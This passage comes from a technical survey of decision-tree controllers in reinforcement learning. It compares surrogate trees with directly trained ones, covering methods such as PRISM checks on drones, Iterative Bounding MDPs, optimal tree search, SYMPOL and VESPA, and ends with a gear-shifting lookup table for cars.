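PRISM checked an approximate model of how the trees run. At each leaf, the model sometimes takes a random action instead of the tree's, to allow for the states in which the network would act differently. It also considers drones in pairs, replaces the rest of the team with random behaviour estimated from 1,000 recorded runs, and adds up the collision risks of all pairs. The researchers put the error from this estimate at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the total error could reach 1.68 points. An error of that size would exceed the 1% threshold by itself, although the researchers describe the total risk as still well below it.

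For six properties, they compare PRISM's results with 10,000 simulated episodes of the networks. The table restates all six as probabilities of failure.

| Failure | Tree model | Networks | Difference in points | Tree model's excess over networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | about 50% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | 17% |
| Drones come too close | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.6 | 27% |
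| The team captures no target | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0.6 | 38% |
| The team misses at least one target | 56.2% | 51.8% | 4.4 | 8% |
| No coordinated capture | 17.6% | 13.9% | 3.7 | 27% |

The researchers emphasize that the safety results differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, but the probabilities are so small that even these gaps can be large in proportion. For collisions, the gap is 0.1 points, and the model's figure is about 50% higher than the networks', though rounding makes that estimate very rough. Missing a target has the largest gap in points but the smallest in proportion.

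In all six rows the tree model is more pessimistic than the networks, which is the safer kind of error, though this isn't guaranteed for another team or property. The researchers explain the good match on safety by noting that only 7% of the disagreements between tree and network occur when drones are close to colliding. But drones may spend much less than 7% of their time that close together, in which case the trees disagree with the networks more often there than elsewhere.

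The simulation is the best evidence about the networks. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of 10,000 episodes, which puts the risk well under 1% for the tested starting positions. This estimate does not depend on the tree.

### The case for deploying the tree

If the tree takes over from the network, a proof about the tree is a proof about the controller.

Cynthia Rudin argued for this approach in a well-known 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Vos and Verwer (2023) draw on two of her points in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*. The first is that explanations of a complex model can't capture all of it, so they can mislead the people who rely on them. The second is that readable models don't always perform worse, though people often assume they do. If a readable tree performs as well as the network on the task at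 hand, there is little reason to keep the network and argue about how well a surrogate describes it.

On some tasks, though, the tree performs worse than the network, sometimes much worse, which can itself be a safety problem. A lunar lander that crashes is unsafe even if anyone can read the tree controlling it. For an agent that has to work, a good network with an imperfect explanation may be the better choice.

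How much performance is lost by using a tree depends partly on how the tree is obtained. A small tree that copies a network may be unable to carry out the network's plan. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* with a car that drives 50 units along a three-lane road. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning.) The first lane has no potholes but gives 10% less reward per unit, while the other two have potholes that each subtract 5 points. The best driver weaves around the potholes and scores close to 50. A tree too small to store the pothole locations should stay in the first lane and score 45, but if it copies the best driver, it tries to weave anyway and hits the potholes.

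### Training a tree directly

Topin and colleagues avoid copying by changing the task so that the agent has to act like a tree. At the start of each decision, the agent doesn't see the state. It knows only the range of each feature, such as a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. It can then do one of two things:

- ask whether a feature is above some value, which costs a small penalty and narrows the known range;
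- take a real action, after which the ranges reset and the next decision begins.

In Mountain Car, the agent could check whether the velocity is above 0. If it is, the agent pushes right. If not, the known range shrinks to −0.07 to 0, and the agent pushes left. Each check is an inner node and each real action is a leaf, so following both outcomes of every check gives the whole tree. A neural network can choose the checks and actions during training, and the tree then replaces it without any loss. A second network, which estimates future reward, can use the full state during training because it isn't used to choose actions afterwards.

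Topin and colleagues combined this with three learning algorithms and compared the results with VIPER over 50 runs. On CartPole, all methods came within two points of the maximum return of 200 with trees of depth 2. In a production task where some items require others, the direct trees had an average depth of about 4 and VIPER's about 6, with nearly the same return. On the pothole road, the best direct version had a return of 49.2, compared with 46.3 for VIPER. Another direct version had a return of 45.4 with an average depth of only 1.0, which suggests that it mostly chose the first lane.

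This method makes learning harder, because every real action now takes several decisions. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) write in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that this limits the method to very simple tasks.

**Optimal trees.** For small tasks, a solver can search for the best tree of a given size. Vos and Verwer assume that the task has a finite list of states and that all the transition probabilities are known. Let x(s, a) be how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The solver maximizes the total reward

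Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the expected reward for that action. One set of constraints makes the frequencies consistent, so that the agent leaves each state as often as it starts there or arrives there, after discounting. Another set allows x(s, a) to be above zero only if the tree chooses action a in state s. The solver keeps improving its tree while lowering an upper limit on what any tree of that size could earn. When the two meet, the tree is provably the best.

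They tried trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests, on 13 tasks with a two-hour limit. The trees came close to the best policy of any kind on eight tasks, and the solver proved that it had found the best depth-3 tree on seven. The table shows some of the results on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. VIPER's trees had the same depth and learned from a perfect controller.

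| Task | States | VIPER | Direct search | Proved best for its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

The XOR task rewards the kind of rule that CART's greedy search misses, so VIPER's low score there comes at least partly from CART. On the large frozen lake, where the agent has to cross a slippery grid without falling into holes, VIPER does badly because it copies the expert. Its tree uses some of its few leaves on a part of the lake that the expert often crosses but the tree never reaches, and then falls into holes elsewhere. Tic-tac-toe was the largest of the 13 tasks, with 2,424 states, and there the search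 ran out of time and did worse than VIPER. Continuous tasks such as Mountain Car don't have a finite list of states.

A direct search can also pick a simple policy when a task has several equally good ones, which a surrogate can't do. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) gives an example in which one optimal policy fits in a tree of depth 2, but the one that a standard program computes doesn't fit even in a tree of depth 5.

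**SYMPOL.** Marton and colleagues train trees with PPO, as others train networks. Slightly moving a threshold often doesn't change a tree's actions, so PPO alone would provide little information about how to adjust the tree. Their method, SYMPOL, uses hard yes-or-no tests when the agent acts, but treats each test as a smooth curve when computing adjustments. The agent therefore acts with an ordinary axis-aligned tree throughout training, and the tree doesn't need to be converted at the end.

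The trees averaged 50.5 nodes after redundant branches were removed. The copied trees in the next table, made with a method similar to DAgger, average 60.3 nodes at depth 5 and 291.6 at depth 8.

| Task | SYMPOL | Copy, depth 5 | Copy, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Mountain Car, continuous actions | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
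| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |

The first three tasks support Rudin's side of the argument, since a small tree loses little or no performance. On LunarLander, direct training helps but leaves the tree nearly 300 points behind the network and far below the 200 that counts as solving the task. Other trees have solved it. Engelhardt and colleagues passed 200 with three oblique tests, and Ringer and Tokic did so with a large axis-aligned tree. The shortfall therefore shows how much a restriction to about 50 nodes and one feature per test can lower a tree's score, rather than a limit on trees in general.

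Marton and colleagues also give an example of reading a tree that is itself the controller. They trained an agent to cross a small grid with lava, where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree showed that the agent keeps an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and avoids stepping into lava, but never looks for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from reading the tree. Retraining with random positions fixed this. If the tree had been a surrogate for a network, they would first have had to check whether the network also followed the wall.

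### Faults in a tree that is in control

A directly trained tree can still be unsafe. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) checked SYMPOL's CartPole trees for safety over 200 steps. None of the trees with a nearly perfect return passed, and one was proved safe for only 27 steps.

Their checker starts with a box that contains all the starting states. It cuts the box along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece has a single action, and moves each piece forward one step with the equations of motion. It then draws a new box around the result and repeats. If no box ever leaves the safe region, this proves the tree is safe. The new boxes are slightly too large, however, so the check can fail even when no real episode leaves the safe region.

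When a check fails, VESPA traces the box that failed back to earlier states and starts half of the new training episodes there. On CartPole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, which is still less than half of the target. It worked much better on Mountain Car with continuous actions, where the goal is to prove that the car reaches the flag within 200 steps from every permitted start. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA turned an unsafe tree into a provably safe one. The runs are not all independent, though, because they include pruned and unpruned versions of the same trees.

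### From a network to a gear table

In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) had a practical reason to replace the network. They wanted to use reinforcement learning to choose gears in an automatic car, but the international safety standard for car software does not cover machine learning. Engineers in the industry use lookup tables, which they can inspect and correct by hand.

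They trained networks in a simulator to save fuel while following a prescribed speed. The state has three features, namely the car's speed, the engine's speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. With so few features, they could query a network on an even grid of 100 values per feature, a million states in all, and fit a tree to the answers. The tree's thresholds then become the row and column boundaries of a table. With Nᵢ thresholds on feature i, the table has

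(N₁ + 1) · (N₂ + 1) · (N₃ + 1)

entries. A tree of depth 3 gave two thresholds for the car's speed, four for the engine's and one for the pedal, so its table has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. The table grows much faster than the tree. With 21 thresholds per feature, which a tree of depth 6 has room for, it would have 10,648 entries.

This is the half of the table for a lightly pressed pedal, with identical rows merged:

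| Engine speed (rpm) | Car up to 20 km/h | 20 to 40 km/h | Above 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,091 | gear 2 | gear 6 | gear 8 |
| 2,091 to 3,667 | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 8 |
| Above 3,667 | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 5 |

The gear 5 in the corner looks odd, and it showed up in the test drive when the tree once shifted down to gear 5 while the network and the existing controller both stayed in gear 8. Laflamme and colleagues attribute this to the tree's small depth. As in toy Pong, only the tree made the mistake, but here the mistake matters because the tree would run in the car. An engineer can change the entry to 8 and run the test again. The full table also has a threshold at 3,545 rpm that changes no entry in either half, so 24 entries would be enough.

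On the standard driving test used for training, the network achieved 46.50 miles per gallon, the tree 40.88 and the existing controller 38.76. The tree keeps only about 27% of the network's improvement over the existing controller. It followed the prescribed speed better than both, with no faults, while the other two had eight each. Across 34 networks, trees came reliably close to their network's fuel economy only at a depth of about 9. The small trees also did worse and varied more on driving tests they had not been trained for.

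All these results come from simulation. Both the network and the tree change gear far more often than the existing controller, because the reward included fuel and speed but not passenger comfort or gearbox wear.
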